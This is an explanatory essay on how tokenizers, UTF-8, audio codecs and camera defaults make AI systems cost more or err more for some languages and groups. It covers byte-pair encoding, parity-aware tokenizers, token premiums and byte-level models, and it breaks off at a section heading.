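# Tokenizers, codecs and sensor defaults as hidden value choices in AI systems

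## What happens to text, sound and images before a model learns

In machine learning, preprocessing is the work that hardware and software do on text, sound or images before the main model receives them. A *preprocessing step* is a single fixed operation, such as cutting a sentence into pieces, filtering a recording or compressing a photo. Most steps have settings, and a *default* is the setting a step uses when nobody changes it. Engineers tuned these defaults on particular groups of people, texts or scenes. A setting that suits one group may raise costs for another or lead to more mistakes about it. Auditors who examine only the finished model will either miss these differences or blame the wrong component for them.

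### From the user to the model

When someone types a question into a chatbot, software first normalises the text, so that a character with several possible encodings ends up with just one, and then usually splits it at the spaces. A program called the *tokenizer* then uses a fixed vocabulary to turn the text into *tokens*. A token is a piece of text, from one byte to a whole word or more, that a language model handles as one unit. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how tokenizer choice affects language models, explains that a tokenizer with "dogs" in its vocabulary represents the animal and the plural in one token, while another needs two. Developers mostly build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding (BPE), which repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair of units. The model receives the tokens' ID numbers rather than letters.

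Speech goes through more steps than text. A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage many thousands of times a second. For live speech, OpenAI accepts raw audio only at 24,000 measurements per second, enough to represent frequencies up to 12,000 hertz, and also takes two compressed formats from the telephone network. If a developer specifies no format, OpenAI by default reads the incoming bytes as 16-bit, single-channel sound at 24,000 measurements per second. Developers can also turn on noise reduction, with one setting for near microphones and one for far ones. This filters the sound before it reaches the speech detector or the model, according to OpenAI's *Client Secrets*, a reference page for developers.

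A *codec*, a method for compressing and restoring sound or images, has often already shrunk the recording for transmission. A speech recogniser then uses a *speech front-end*, the steps that turn the sound wave into its numerical input. The usual front-end groups frequencies along the mel scale, which is meant to match how listeners judge pitch. Some newer systems instead use a *neural codec*, which learns its compression from example data.

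Before a user sends a photo of a face, the camera has already set the exposure (how much light the sensor collects), corrected for the colour of the lighting, squeezed the range of brightness into the levels an image file can hold, and compressed the result, typically as a JPEG. The AI company then processes the file further. Anthropic's *Vision*, the image guide for its Claude models, describes cutting each picture into blocks of 28 by 28 pixels and counting each block as one visual token. A picture of 1000 by 1000 pixels therefore uses 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. Oversized pictures are shrunk first, unless the developer asks for an error message instead. A frame of 3840 by 2160 pixels is reduced to 2576 by 1449 on the newer models and 1456 by 819 on the others, which leaves about 45 and 14 percent of the original pixels. The guide warns that repeated lossy compression can hurt performance.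 It also states that Claude receives no metadata, so the exposure settings the camera recorded never reach the model.

### Unequal cost and lost information

These steps can treat people unequally in two ways. A modern tokenizer normally loses nothing, since joining its tokens restores the original text, but it needs more tokens for some languages than for others. Providers bill by the token, and a model can take in only a limited number at once, so a user whose language needs three times as many tokens as English pays three times as much for the same question and can fit in a third as much text. Researchers call this ratio the *token premium*, the number of tokens needed for a text in one language divided by the number needed for the same content in English. They compute it on *parallel text*, which is the same sentences in several languages. A related measure, *fertility*, is the average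 number of tokens per word.

Normalisation can merge spellings that a writer meant to keep apart. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "coöperate" turning into "cooperate". Some older tokenizers also replace characters missing from their vocabulary with a single "unknown" symbol, which loses the original characters.

Codecs, speech front-ends and camera sensors are mostly *lossy*, meaning they discard information that no later step can recover. The pattern for images is the reverse of the one for text. Two portraits of the same dimensions produce the same number of visual tokens, but the camera may have kept far more detail of one face than of the other.

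That no later step can repair the damage is a theorem, the *data processing inequality*. Let y be the fact of interest (which word someone spoke, say, or whose face is in the picture), let x be the original signal, and let z be whatever a preprocessing step makes of x. Provided that z depends on y only through x, then

I(x, y) ≥ I(z, y),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In words, the processed signal can hold at most as much information about the fact as the original did. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) describes the mechanism plainly: information disappears when different messages converge to the same message. If a camera records two dark shades of brown as the same black, no software can work out from that pixel which shade was there. Software can still guess, and guess well, from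 the surrounding pixels and from thousands of other photos. But then the missing detail comes from those other photos, and if they show mostly other kinds of faces, so will the guess.

In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) show that preprocessing can also reduce errors. It can never do so for an ideal classifier, which knows the true probabilities, but it can help a great deal when a classifier has to learn from a finite number of examples, as real ones do. They study two classes of data with random noise around each average, and a classifier that estimates the two averages and assigns each new case to the nearer one. They prove that, with equal numbers of training examples per class, a suitable reduction in the number of measurements always lowers the approximate error rate.

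With 1,000 measurements per case, ten training examples per class, and true averages four standard deviations apart, their formula gives an error rate of about 30 percent. Reducing the measurements to 100 in the right way lowers the error rate to about 10 percent, compared with 2.3 percent for the ideal classifier.

In the proof, "the right way" means keeping the entire difference between the two classes and discarding only variation that is irrelevant to telling them apart. A preprocessing step therefore helps to the extent that what it discards does not matter for the task, and whether it matters can depend on the person. A noise filter that engineers tuned on one set of voices may remove the part of the sound that distinguishes two words when someone else says them, and the theorem offers no guarantee for that speaker.

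### Whom the steps were tuned on

Some of the steps that prepare data for a model involve learning too. Developers fit a tokenizer to a body of text, and *TokSuite* traces the differences between vocabularies to the data, the learning algorithm and the rules for splitting text beforehand. A tokenizer fitted to web pages full of the typo "teh" may well give "teh" its own token, while one fitted to carefully edited books would not. Neural codecs learn from recordings or pictures in a similar way. Developers usually freeze tokenizers and codecs before training the main model, which then has to work with their output.

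Freezing a step also makes it easy to reuse in other projects. Alqahtani and colleagues write that many teams reuse an existing model's tokenizer, often without testing whether it suits the new language or subject. Their position paper, which has no new experiments, objects to calling tokenization "preprocessing" because they consider it a core modelling decision. Tokenization can be both, because "preprocessing" only means that a step happens early, and an early step can still be important.

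The *reference population* of a preprocessing step is the people, texts or scenes used to tune or test it. For a tokenizer, it is the text used to build the vocabulary; for a noise filter, it is the voices and rooms in the test recordings. For colour film, it long included the light-skinned women on test prints known as Shirley cards. The reference population may not resemble the eventual users, and developers may not have chosen it carefully.

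In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into three kinds. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises them, *pre-existing* bias has its roots in social institutions and practices, *technical* bias arises from technical constraints, and *emergent* bias arises in the context of use. A tokenizer vocabulary built from web text dominated by English carries over a pre-existing imbalance. An image file with too few brightness levels for the darkest parts of a scene reflects a technical constraint. Emergent bias appears when a team takes a tokenizer that worked acceptably for its first users into a market where people write another language. For example, Alqahtani and colleagues mention that other developers had to expand the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2 tokenizer from 32,000 tokens to 61,000 for Arabic.

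### When is a default a value choice?

Not every unequal result reveals a value judgement. Somebody who takes photos in near darkness will get poor ones because few photons reached the sensor, and it would be silly to accuse the sensor's designers of favouritism on that ground alone. A default deserves to be called a value choice when three things hold:

1. A workable alternative existed.
2. The alternative would have spread cost or error differently among people.
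3. The rule by which someone selected the default gave some people more weight than others.

The vocabulary of a typical tokenizer meets all three conditions. Alqahtani and colleagues cite adaptations for Arabic and Southeast Asian languages that narrowed the gaps in token length without harming performance in English, so an alternative existed and it distributed the burden differently across languages. The vocabulary meets the third condition because BPE selects by frequency, which gives people with more text in the corpus more influence. OpenAI's 24 kHz default probably fails the second condition, since it is hard to see which speakers would gain from a higher rate.

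American discrimination law contains a similar test. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes how a "disparate impact" claim proceeds in employment, lending or housing. The plaintiff shows that a decision process produces unequal results by race or gender, for example. The defendant may answer that the process serves a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can then point to a "less discriminatory alternative", another process that would meet the need equally well with less disparity. For predictive models, *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a firm can almost certainly find such an alternative with some effort, because many models have the same overall accuracy but make mistakes on different people. Whether this also holds for codecs or cameras would need to be tested.

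A workable alternative must also be one that can reasonably be expected to work on new cases. Laufer and colleagues prove that, as long as no two applicants are identical, there is a decision rule with perfect accuracy on one dataset and zero disparity on another. It accepts all the good applicants in the first dataset and everybody in the second. Such a rule is useless, and they conclude that results on existing data cannot settle what counts as an alternative. Similarly, a tokenizer that stored every sentence of a parallel test set as a single token would give every language a token premium of exactly one on that test, but it would benefit nobody.

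A default is often just the setting that worked best, but what counts as best depends on what the engineers optimised and which people they included in the total. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, argue that specifying an objective function, the quantity that an optimisation maximises or minimises, "immediately invokes values judgements". Choosing the constraints and what to measure involves further judgements. They note that people sometimes choose a measure of error merely because it is easy to compute with.

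In an invented example, a team must choose between two vocabularies for a corpus that is 90 percent English and 10 percent Tamil. Vocabulary A shortens English by 10 percent and Tamil not at all, while vocabulary B shortens English by 5 percent and Tamil by 40 percent. Averaged over the corpus, A saves 9 percent and B saves 8.5 percent, so A is the more efficient choice. If the two languages get equal weight, however, A saves 5 percent and B saves 22.5 percent. Both calculations are correct, and they favor different vocabularies only because they give Tamil speakers different weight.

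A is a value choice, but a company with nine English-speaking customers for every Tamil speaker might defend it well. The company can't avoid the choice by giving up vocabularies and feeding the model raw bytes. As Alqahtani and colleagues observe, that moves the design decision elsewhere and makes sequences much longer.

The test is meant to apply regardless of intent, as disparate impact doctrine does, unlike the rules on deliberate discrimination. Preprocessing adds another reason to leave intent out, because a team that inherits a tokenizer may never have considered Tamil, yet its Tamil-speaking users still pay for the extra tokens. Counting only deliberate choices would shield the least examined defaults from criticism.

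### Three rival sources of a gap

A measured gap between two groups can come from the signal itself, the preprocessing step or the main model's training data. The gap might be a token premium, or a difference in *word error rate* (wrongly inserted, deleted or substituted words as a share of the words actually spoken) or *false match rate* (how often a face recognition system takes two different people for the same person). The signals may differ because one language needs more characters than another for the same content, or because one face reflects less light. The training data may contain fewer examples from one of the groups. If it contains little speech in a particular accent, adding more can help where a better codec would not, but more data cannot restore what a codec discarded.

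Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, begin to separate the effects of tokenizers from those of training data. They collected 1,813 matched pairs of American and British spellings and vocabulary. In 21 public datasets for the later stages of training, American forms made up 76 percent of nearly 29 million occurrences. Tokenizers also generally encoded the American form in fewer tokens. To check whether token counts fully explained models' preference for American forms, they compared only texts in which both versions had the same number of tokens. All ten models they tested still gave the British version a lower probability per token. Length cannot explain that remaining gap, and the training data is the most likely cause.

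*The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared texts in standard American English with versions of the same texts in five other varieties. The Appalachian, African American and Chicano English versions typically took more tokens, while the Indian and Singaporean English versions took fewer. Because the ranking was the same in every family of tokenizers, the paper concludes that the bias comes from the structure of the dialect text and not from any particular algorithm. The consistent ranking is good evidence against blaming the algorithms, but weaker evidence that the text alone is responsible, because different algorithms produce similar vocabularies if developers fit them to similarly lopsided corpora. A better experiment would refit one algorithm on equal amounts of each dialect and measure how much of the gap remained.

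## How a tokenizer is trained, and whose text it shortens most

To train a tokenizer, developers convert a large body of text to bytes, split it into chunks, merge adjacent pieces that often occur together into tokens, and stop when the vocabulary is full. Each step can shorten text in one language more than text in another.

### Characters become bytes

A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and UTF-8 is the convention by which nearly all web pages turn characters into bytes. Ken Thompson devised it in September 1992 for an operating system called Plan 9, as Yergeau recounts in *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (2003), the document that specifies it for the internet. The number of bytes depends on where a character stands in Unicode, the worldwide catalogue of characters:

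| Position in Unicode (hexadecimal) | Bytes per character | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 to 007F | 1 | basic Latin letters, digits, common punctuation |
| 0080 to 07FF | 2 | many accented Latin letters, Greek, Cyrillic, Arabic |
| 0800 to FFFF | 3 | Devanagari, Burmese, Thai, Korean, most Chinese characters |
| 10000 to 10FFFF | 4 | rare Chinese characters, most emoji |

Devanagari, the script of Hindi, Marathi and Nepali, sits at positions 0900 to 097F, so each of its characters takes three bytes. The English greeting "hello" takes 5 bytes, while the Hindi greeting "नमस्ते" (namaste), which is six characters in Unicode, takes 18. Part of the difference is overhead. Kim notes in *The Right Byte First* (2026) that 8 of the 24 bits in a three-byte character only mark its length and which bytes continue it.

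Thompson had a good reason to give Latin letters the short codes. These codes match ASCII, the American character set that existing programs used, so every plain ASCII file was already valid UTF-8 and old software kept working. Other Unicode encodings used units larger than a byte, which Yergeau says makes them hard to use in many applications. UTF-16, for example, uses two bytes for a Devanagari character but also two for every English letter. UTF-8 was therefore designed around existing software more than around a group of readers.

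That reason mostly no longer applies when the bytes are input to a language model. The input doesn't need to pass through a file parser from 1992, and a program can convert text from one encoding to another instantly. UTF-8 was easy to defend as a file format, but most developers inherit it by default as the alphabet from which a tokenizer builds its vocabulary.

### Splitting at spaces and apostrophes

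Before any merging, a step called pre-tokenization cuts the text into chunks by a fixed rule, usually at spaces and punctuation. No token may cross a cut, so a text can never have fewer tokens than chunks, however large the vocabulary. Vietnamese, for instance, puts a space between syllables, so a two-syllable word can never become a single token if the rule cuts at spaces.

Many current tokenizers split text using variants of the rule that OpenAI wrote for GPT-2 in 2019. *MoTo* (Altıntaş and Raffel, 2026) shows how much of that rule is specific to English. One part splits contractions, so "don't" becomes "don" and "'t". The same pattern cuts the Turkish "Türkiye'de" ("in Turkey") into "Türkiye", "'d" and "e", splitting the suffix "-de". Splitting at the apostrophe also prevents the French "l'école" ("the school") from becoming one token, whereas a French tokenizer with a different rule learned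 it as one. Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words, so splitting at spaces leaves chunks so long that training becomes impractical, and developers have to add another rule.

These mistakes are easy to fix for any one language. They persist because one rule has to serve every language in the corpus, and whoever writes it tends to test it on the languages they can read.

### Merging pairs until the vocabulary is full

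Byte-pair encoding starts with a vocabulary of the 256 possible bytes. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in the corpus, adds the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and replaces every occurrence of the pair with that token. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose. The tokenizer later applies the same merges in the same order to new text.

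Suppose a corpus consists of 90 copies of the word "abcd" in language A and 10 copies of "wxyz" in language B. Each letter is one byte, spaces separate the words, and the vocabulary has room for four merges. At the start every word is four tokens long, which makes 400 tokens in all. The table compares ordinary BPE with a rule that always merges the most frequent pair in whichever language currently has the worst compression. (Ties go to language A, and to the leftmost pair.)

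| Merge | Ordinary BPE | Tokens per word, A and B | Total | Worst-compressed language first | Tokens per word, A and B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + b | 3 and 4 | 310 | a + b | 3 and 4 | 310 |
| 2 | ab + c | 2 and 4 | 220 | w + x | 3 and 3 | 300 |
| 3 | abc + d | 1 and 4 | 130 | ab + c | 2 and 3 | 210 |
| 4 | w + x | 1 and 3 | 120 | wx + y | 2 and 2 | 200 |

Under ordinary BPE, language B gets its first merge only when language A has nothing left to merge. Words in B end up taking three tokens each, while words in A take one. The alternative rule gives both languages two tokens per word, but the whole corpus then takes 200 tokens, two thirds more than the 120 it takes under ordinary BPE.

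With room for two more merges, both rules would finish at one token per word in both languages. The conflict between A and B exists only because the vocabulary is limited. Real vocabularies often have 100,000 entries or more, but real languages have far more than one word each. Every extra entry also adds parameters to the model. A large vocabulary also isn't necessarily spread across many languages. Altıntaş and Raffel found six entries for variants of "hello" in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 2.

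The order of the merges also reflects the makeup of the corpus. The list "ab, abc, abcd, wx" shows that language A was more frequent. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses this order to estimate what data companies trained their tokenizers on. It estimates that about 39 percent of the data for GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, and that about 60 percent of the data for GPT-3.5's was computer code. Outsiders can therefore learn something about a tokenizer's reference population even when the developer publishes only the merge list.

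### Two ways to weigh people

Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, write both rules as optimisation problems. Let m be a list of K merges, and let D be a corpus. The compression rate is the amount of text per token:

CR(D; m) = (units of text in D) / (tokens in D after the merges m)

The unit can be a byte, a word or a line. Ordinary BPE looks for the list that compresses the whole corpus best:

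m* = argmax CR(D; m), over all lists of K merges.

The parity-aware version looks for the list that does best by the worst-compressed language, where D_ℓ is the text in language ℓ:

m* = argmax min_ℓ CR(D_ℓ; m), over all lists of K merges.

Both algorithms are greedy. They take the best next merge at each step and never go back, so they find only approximate solutions.

The amount of text in D does not depend on the merges, so maximising the first quantity is the same as minimising the total number of tokens. In the example, that total is 90 times A's tokens per word plus 10 times B's. This resembles a utilitarian sum, but it adds up pieces of text instead of people. A language's share of the text can be very different from its share of speakers. For *Equity with Efficiency*, a comparison of tokenizers on eleven languages used in Southeast Asia, Lee, Qorib and colleagues (2026) drew a million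 sentences from a large web corpus, keeping the languages in their natural proportions. English supplied 604,793 of them, Tamil 5,799 and Lao 236. Tamil has tens of millions of speakers, yet it would carry roughly one hundredth of English's weight in the merges.

The second objective resembles the maximin principle in political philosophy, which ranks arrangements by how the worst-off fare under them. It counts languages and, like the first objective, takes no account of how many people speak them. The largest experiment by Foroutan and colleagues therefore treats Hawaiian and Mandarin equally. Someone could reasonably prefer a compromise, such as weighting each language by its number of speakers or by a product's expected users. The parity-aware code allows a different kind of compromise. Its hybrid version makes the first half of its merges by the ordinary rule and the rest by the parity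 rule.

### What parity costs in practice

For their main comparison, Foroutan and colleagues trained tokenizers with 128,000 entries on web text in 30 languages. To find which language was worst off before each merge, they used 997 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of sentences translated into many languages. They tested the finished tokenizers on other sentences from the same collection and measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when every language needs equally many tokens for the same content. Ordinary BPE scored 0.064 and the parity-aware version 0.007, a cut of 89 percent. Overall compression did not get worse, going from 0.0275 to 0.0276 lines per token.

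Parity raised the token count by two thirds in the toy example but not here, largely because the languages are weighted differently, as with the English and Tamil vocabularies earlier. The published compression figure comes from a parallel test set, which has the same sentences in every language, so it weights each language equally rather than by use. With equal weights, the toy example shows no increase either, since one token plus three is the same as two plus two.

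In a real tokenizer, moving merges from one language to another can also lengthen the first language's text by less than in the toy example. There, each merge taken from language A adds 90 tokens, because A's only word has not yet been merged into a single token. In a vocabulary of 128,000 entries, the last few thousand merges for English assemble rather rare words, so giving those places to Telugu lengthens English text a little and shortens Telugu text a lot. Languages also share merges. A letter sequence added for Spanish may shorten Portuguese and English text as well, whereas A and B have no letters in common.

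The baseline tokenizer in the experiment was also trained on a less lopsided mix of languages, which gave ordinary BPE less opportunity to favour those with the most text. Foroutan and colleagues sampled each language in proportion to its amount of text raised to the power 1/3.3, a common way to reduce the imbalance in a corpus. Under this rule, a language with nine times as much text as another gets only about twice as many examples, and one with a thousand times as much gets about eight times as many.

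Lee and colleagues did not balance the languages in their tokenizers' training corpus, which makes theirs the harder test. With 90,000 entries, ordinary BPE had a Gini coefficient of 0.220 and parity-aware BPE had one of 0.028. The average token premium fell from 1.73 to 1.24. They then tokenized a training set in which about 90 percent of the sentences were English. It came to 72 billion tokens with ordinary BPE and 82 billion with the parity-aware version, an increase of about 14 percent. For a developer working mostly in English, that is probably a better estimate of the increase than zero, and it is still far below two thirds.

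Adding languages makes parity harder to reach. In experiments by Foroutan and colleagues with 60 languages and a different web corpus, the Gini coefficient fell only from 0.144 to 0.083, and compression worsened by 4 to 5 percent. One known obstacle is that text is split into chunks before merging begins. Once every chunk in a language is a single token, no further merge can shorten its text, even if that language is still the worst off. The researchers therefore offer a version that limits how often the algorithm can select the same language within a window of recent merges.

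They also trained 3-billion-parameter language models with each type of tokenizer and tested them on twelve benchmarks in 22 languages. With the hybrid tokenizer, average scores rose in 14 languages and fell in 6, and most of the differences were within the margin of error. This is good evidence against a large loss in performance, but not against a small one. The models used hybrid tokenizers from another training run, with Gini coefficients of about 0.03, so the experiment did not test the tokenizer that achieved 0.007. In some languages, the models scored close to chance with every tokenizer. In Bengali, for example, the model with ordinary BPE scored 24.95 percent, while random answers would score 25 percent.

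Lee and colleagues tested the unmixed rule in models of 1.5 billion parameters. These models scored slightly below those using ordinary BPE on all six classification benchmarks, three in English and three multilingual. The difference was 1.2 percentage points on an English sentence-completion test and 2.3 on a multilingual causal-reasoning test. So "no systematic loss" is fair for the hybrid in the first experiment, but a developer who adopts the unmixed rule should probably expect slightly lower accuracy at this scale.

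### Equal data, unequal tokens

Parity-aware BPE changes how languages share one vocabulary. If sharing were the only reason tokenizers shorten some languages' text more than others', the gap would disappear when each language had its own tokenizer, trained on the same amount of text and with the same vocabulary size.

For *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025), Arnett, Chang and colleagues trained about 7,000 tokenizers for 97 languages, each on a single language. In the main comparison, they trained every tokenizer on 300 megabytes of text and varied the vocabulary size and the training algorithm. They then counted how many tokens each language needed for parallel sentences. Even with equal amounts of training text, the counts differed widely between languages. Raising the vocabulary size for all languages together lowered the counts but did not significantly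 narrow the spread.

The mix of languages in a corpus therefore cannot be the whole cause, since each of these tokenizers was trained on only one language. To look for other causes, the researchers fitted regressions on the tokenizers with 65,536 entries. The overlap between a tokenizer's training text and the test sentences explained 24 percent of the variance in token counts, the average length of the tokens explained 17 percent, and the proportion of spaces in the text explained 16 percent. These factors are correlated, and together they explained only 30 percent.

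A regression like this cannot separate causes from correlates, so Arnett and colleagues also intervened on each factor. Overlap had the strongest correlation, but trying to change it helped least. They retrained tokenizers for seven languages with especially high token counts, including Khmer, Maltese and Burmese, using parallel text so that the subject matter matched the English. Token counts changed by about 1 percent. However, the new training text did not overlap significantly more with the test sentences than the old text had. The experiment therefore shows that parallel training text is a poor remedy, but it is less conclusive about whether overlap matters.

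Choosing a vocabulary size for each language worked much better. For every language, the researchers fitted a curve to the token counts at different vocabulary sizes and used it to predict the size that would bring the test text to a common target of 56,000 tokens. Tokenizers built to those sizes had about 15 percent of the variance of tokenizers with a uniform size. A developer who gives each language the same number of vocabulary entries therefore leaves users of some languages paying for more tokens for the same text.

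Letting merges cross spaces also helped. Languages differ widely in how much a single word can express. One word of Eastern Canadian Inuktitut can mean "They wanted to catch a walrus", but a rule that stops every merge at a space splits the English version into at least six tokens. Arnett and colleagues used an existing method, SuperBPE, that allows *superwords*, which are tokens that span several words, such as "of the". Superword tokenizers had lower average token counts and less variation between languages at every vocabulary size they tried. They raise the possibility that this compression could go too far, because a model does a fixed amount of computation per token and would therefore do less on the same text. They did not test this, since they trained no language models.

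Altıntaş and Raffel trained models on a related design, MoTo ("Mixture of Tokenizers"), which has a separate tokenizer for each of 21 languages, each with its own splitting rule and 8,000 entries. Merging duplicate tokens into a shared list brings the total below 120,000. Software sends each text to the tokenizer for its language. Compression and parity improved for all twenty languages other than English, and models with about a billion parameters performed better in 18 of the 21 languages. They kept their performance in English with far fewer English entries than usual, which fits the idea that the last few thousand add little.

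MoTo gives every language the same 8,000 entries by default, so the results of Arnett and colleagues suggest that some inequality will remain. The software also needs the language to be identified before it can split the text. An automatic language identifier can predict it, but many people switch languages mid-sentence, and a message that mixes Turkish and German in this way has no obvious tokenizer.

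### Do byte-level models remove the problem?

Some differences between languages remained even with tailored vocabulary sizes and superwords. They were related to how many characters a language needs for the same content and how many bytes UTF-8 uses for each character. This complicates a popular proposal to drop the vocabulary and give the model raw bytes. With only 256 possible tokens, languages would no longer compete for tokens, but the length of a text in tokens would be its length in bytes. UTF-8, designed in 1992, already makes that length differ between languages.

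Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, measured what each language pays. They define the *byte premium* of a language as the bytes it needs for a text divided by the bytes English needs for the same content, and they computed it for 1,155 languages. It breaks down into three factors:

byte premium of A = (bytes per character in A) × (characters in A / characters in English) × (characters per byte in English).

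The last factor is very close to one, because nearly every character in English text takes one byte. The first factor comes from the encoding, and the second from the language and its script. These two can offset each other. Chinese characters mostly take three bytes each, but Chinese needs far fewer characters than English to express the same content. Burmese also takes three bytes per character, but it doesn't have a similarly low character count to offset them.

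On FLORES, the byte premium is 3.51 for Burmese and 3.94 for Shan, another language of Myanmar. These premiums would apply to a model such as Google's ByT5, which reads one byte at a time. Both are large, but smaller than the 11.7 that Lee and colleagues cite for Burmese with GPT-4's tokenizer. Byte-level input removes the inequality that comes from the merges, but not the part that comes from UTF-8 and the writing system.

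The size of that part also depends on the text used to measure it. On NLLB, a bigger collection of translations, Arnett, Chang and Bergen measured a premium of 5.10 for Burmese. The two collections agree well on which languages have high premiums (the correlation is 0.92), but an auditor who quotes a single number for one language should say which text it came from.

Another experiment in the same paper helps separate the effect of the encoding from that of the language. The researchers compressed the parallel texts with gzip, a file compressor, and measured them again. A premium of 4.0 shrank to roughly 1.7. A compressor removes only what it can predict from the rest of the file, and UTF-8 text in one script has many predictable bytes because neighbouring characters mostly begin with the same byte. Most of the excess therefore looks like repetition that a better code could avoid. Some of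 the remaining premium probably reflects the language, the script or the translation, but gzip is imperfect, so it cannot give an exact split.

Another approach is to replace the byte encoding itself. *MYTE* (2024) describes a scheme that reassigns the byte values of capital Latin letters, among others, to morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, MYTE had an average token premium of only 1.23, about as low as parity-aware BPE, but largely because it made text long in every language. The training set that took 72 billion tokens with ordinary BPE took 269 billion with MYTE, and training took more than four times as long. MYTE did produce the best translations of the four systems they compared, but the extra length makes it a poor solution for someone who pays by the token.

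### Models that learn where to cut

Many recent byte-level models keep sequences short by grouping bytes into patches before the main part of the model processes them. The patches serve as tokens, and the model needs a way to set their boundaries. *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) distinguishes systems that use a fixed external rule, such as SpaceByte, from those that train a boundary predictor together with the language model, such as FlexiTokens.

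Instead of a fixed vocabulary, Meta's Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) uses a small separate model that predicts the next byte, and it starts a new patch where the prediction is uncertain. If that model has seen mostly English, its predictions will be uncertain more often in Lao, which can split Lao text into more patches. Lee and colleagues found that BLT had the highest average premium of the systems they tested, at 2.87 compared with 1.73 for ordinary BPE. Its average for Burmese, Khmer, Lao, Tamil and Thai was 3.38. They attribute this to too little exposure to such scripts. The results fit that explanation, but they did not test it by retraining BLT's small model on balanced text.

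Using a byte model's predictions to build an ordinary fixed vocabulary can cause the same problem. *ByteSpan* (2025) reports that some versions of this method compressed languages with unique writing systems poorly, and that balancing the vocabulary by language counteracted this.

Designers can also tune a learned segmenter to languages that the usual methods serve badly. *H-Net++* (2025) presents one for languages with complex word structure and tests it on Persian. The model needed 12 percent fewer bits per byte than a Persian version of GPT-2, and its chunks came to line up with morphemes during training. These results are encouraging for Persian but provide little evidence about Khmer, because Persian was now the reference population. MAGNET, a 2024 system, has a separate boundary predictor for each script its designers choose to include, and Arnett and colleagues describe its segmentation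 as more equitable.

Developers can also convert a finished token-based language model by retraining its outer parts to read and write bytes, which takes much less compute than training a new one. Kim examined Bwen-8B, a converted version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, in 18 languages that the original tokenizer fragments badly. In each language, the converted model kept at least 97 percent of the cuts that the original tokenizer made inside a sentence, because the conversion trains the boundary predictor to imitate those cuts. A user of such a model sees no tokenizer, and an auditor who looks for a vocabulary file might conclude that there is nothing to inspect.

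Kim also found that UTF-8 itself hampers a learned segmenter. The boundary predictor in these models looks only one byte ahead. In Devanagari, the vowel sign for "i" attaches to the consonant before it, while the letter "ma" starts a new written unit, but both begin with the same byte in UTF-8. Given the same preceding text, the predictor must therefore make the same decision in both cases, and one of the decisions will be wrong if the aim is to keep written units whole. More training cannot help, because the byte that distinguishes the two characters comes later.

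Kim compared this with an encoding that uses two bytes for such characters and puts the more informative one first. Across 17 languages with related scripts, the error rate of small predictors fell from 8.76 percent to 0.06 percent. When Kim kept the two bytes but reversed their order, the error rate was 8.62 percent, so nearly all of the improvement came from the order, not the shorter text. It is not yet known how much a full language model would gain. Byte order doesn't matter for English letters, because each one is a single byte.

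### Who defines equal content

Parity-aware BPE needs parallel text to identify which language it compresses worst. The sentences in that text and the languages they cover are the new reference population. The minimum in its objective is taken only over those languages, so a language left out can be compressed arbitrarily badly without affecting any merge. Burmese, for instance, was among the 60 languages in the larger experiment by Foroutan and colleagues but not among the 30 in the smaller one, which produced the 89 percent figure.

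The results also depend on the test sentences. FLORES consists of English sentences translated into the other languages, and Arnett and colleagues warn that translation quirks or uneven quality may affect their results. A wordy translation makes a tokenizer seem to compress a language worse than it does. The formal prose may also not represent how people type to a chatbot, and one translation per language leaves out dialect differences. Because the parity-aware tokenizers were tuned and tested on parts of the same collection, their near-perfect Gini coefficient may not carry over to other kinds of text.

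Covering another language can take little text. In the main experiment of Foroutan and colleagues, using 100 parallel sentences instead of 997 gave a Gini coefficient of 0.014, still far below the 0.064 of ordinary BPE. Where no parallel text exists, developers can set a target compression rate for each language by hand, but doing so lowered the coefficient only to 0.040.

Developers can also reasonably design a tokenizer to get the best model from a fixed amount of computation, rather than to equalize token counts across languages. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) estimated how strongly a tokenizer should compress each language to do this. The best compression rate was higher for languages that need more bytes for the same content. None of the tokenizers of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and EuroLLM matched these rates. Equalizing token counts also requires compressing those languages more, but the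 two goals may not lead to the same vocabulary. If they conflict, a developer must choose between lower bills for some users and a better model for a given compute budget.

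## What unequal token counts cost speakers of different languages

For a parallel text made up of sentences x₁, x₂ and so on, the token premium of a language L under a given tokenizer is

P(L) = Σ T(xᵢ in L) / Σ T(xᵢ in English),

where T counts the tokens in a sentence. The formula adds up all the tokens before dividing, so long sentences weigh more than short ones, just as they do on a bill.

If a text takes P times as many tokens in language L as in English, it also costs P times as much at the same price per token. A model's context window, its limit on tokens, holds 1/P as much content in L as in English. When P is 4, a window of 128,000 tokens holds content that would take 32,000 tokens in English, so the start of a long conversation drops out of the window sooner.

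Higher token counts slow a model's writing more than its reading. Models write one token after another, so an answer with the same content takes roughly P times as long. They process the tokens of a question together, so that delay is much smaller. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) reports how long RoBERTa, an older model that reads text but does not write it, took to process the same sentences in 200 languages. Shan needed almost 19 times as many tokens as English but only about twice the time.

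### The first measurements, in 2023

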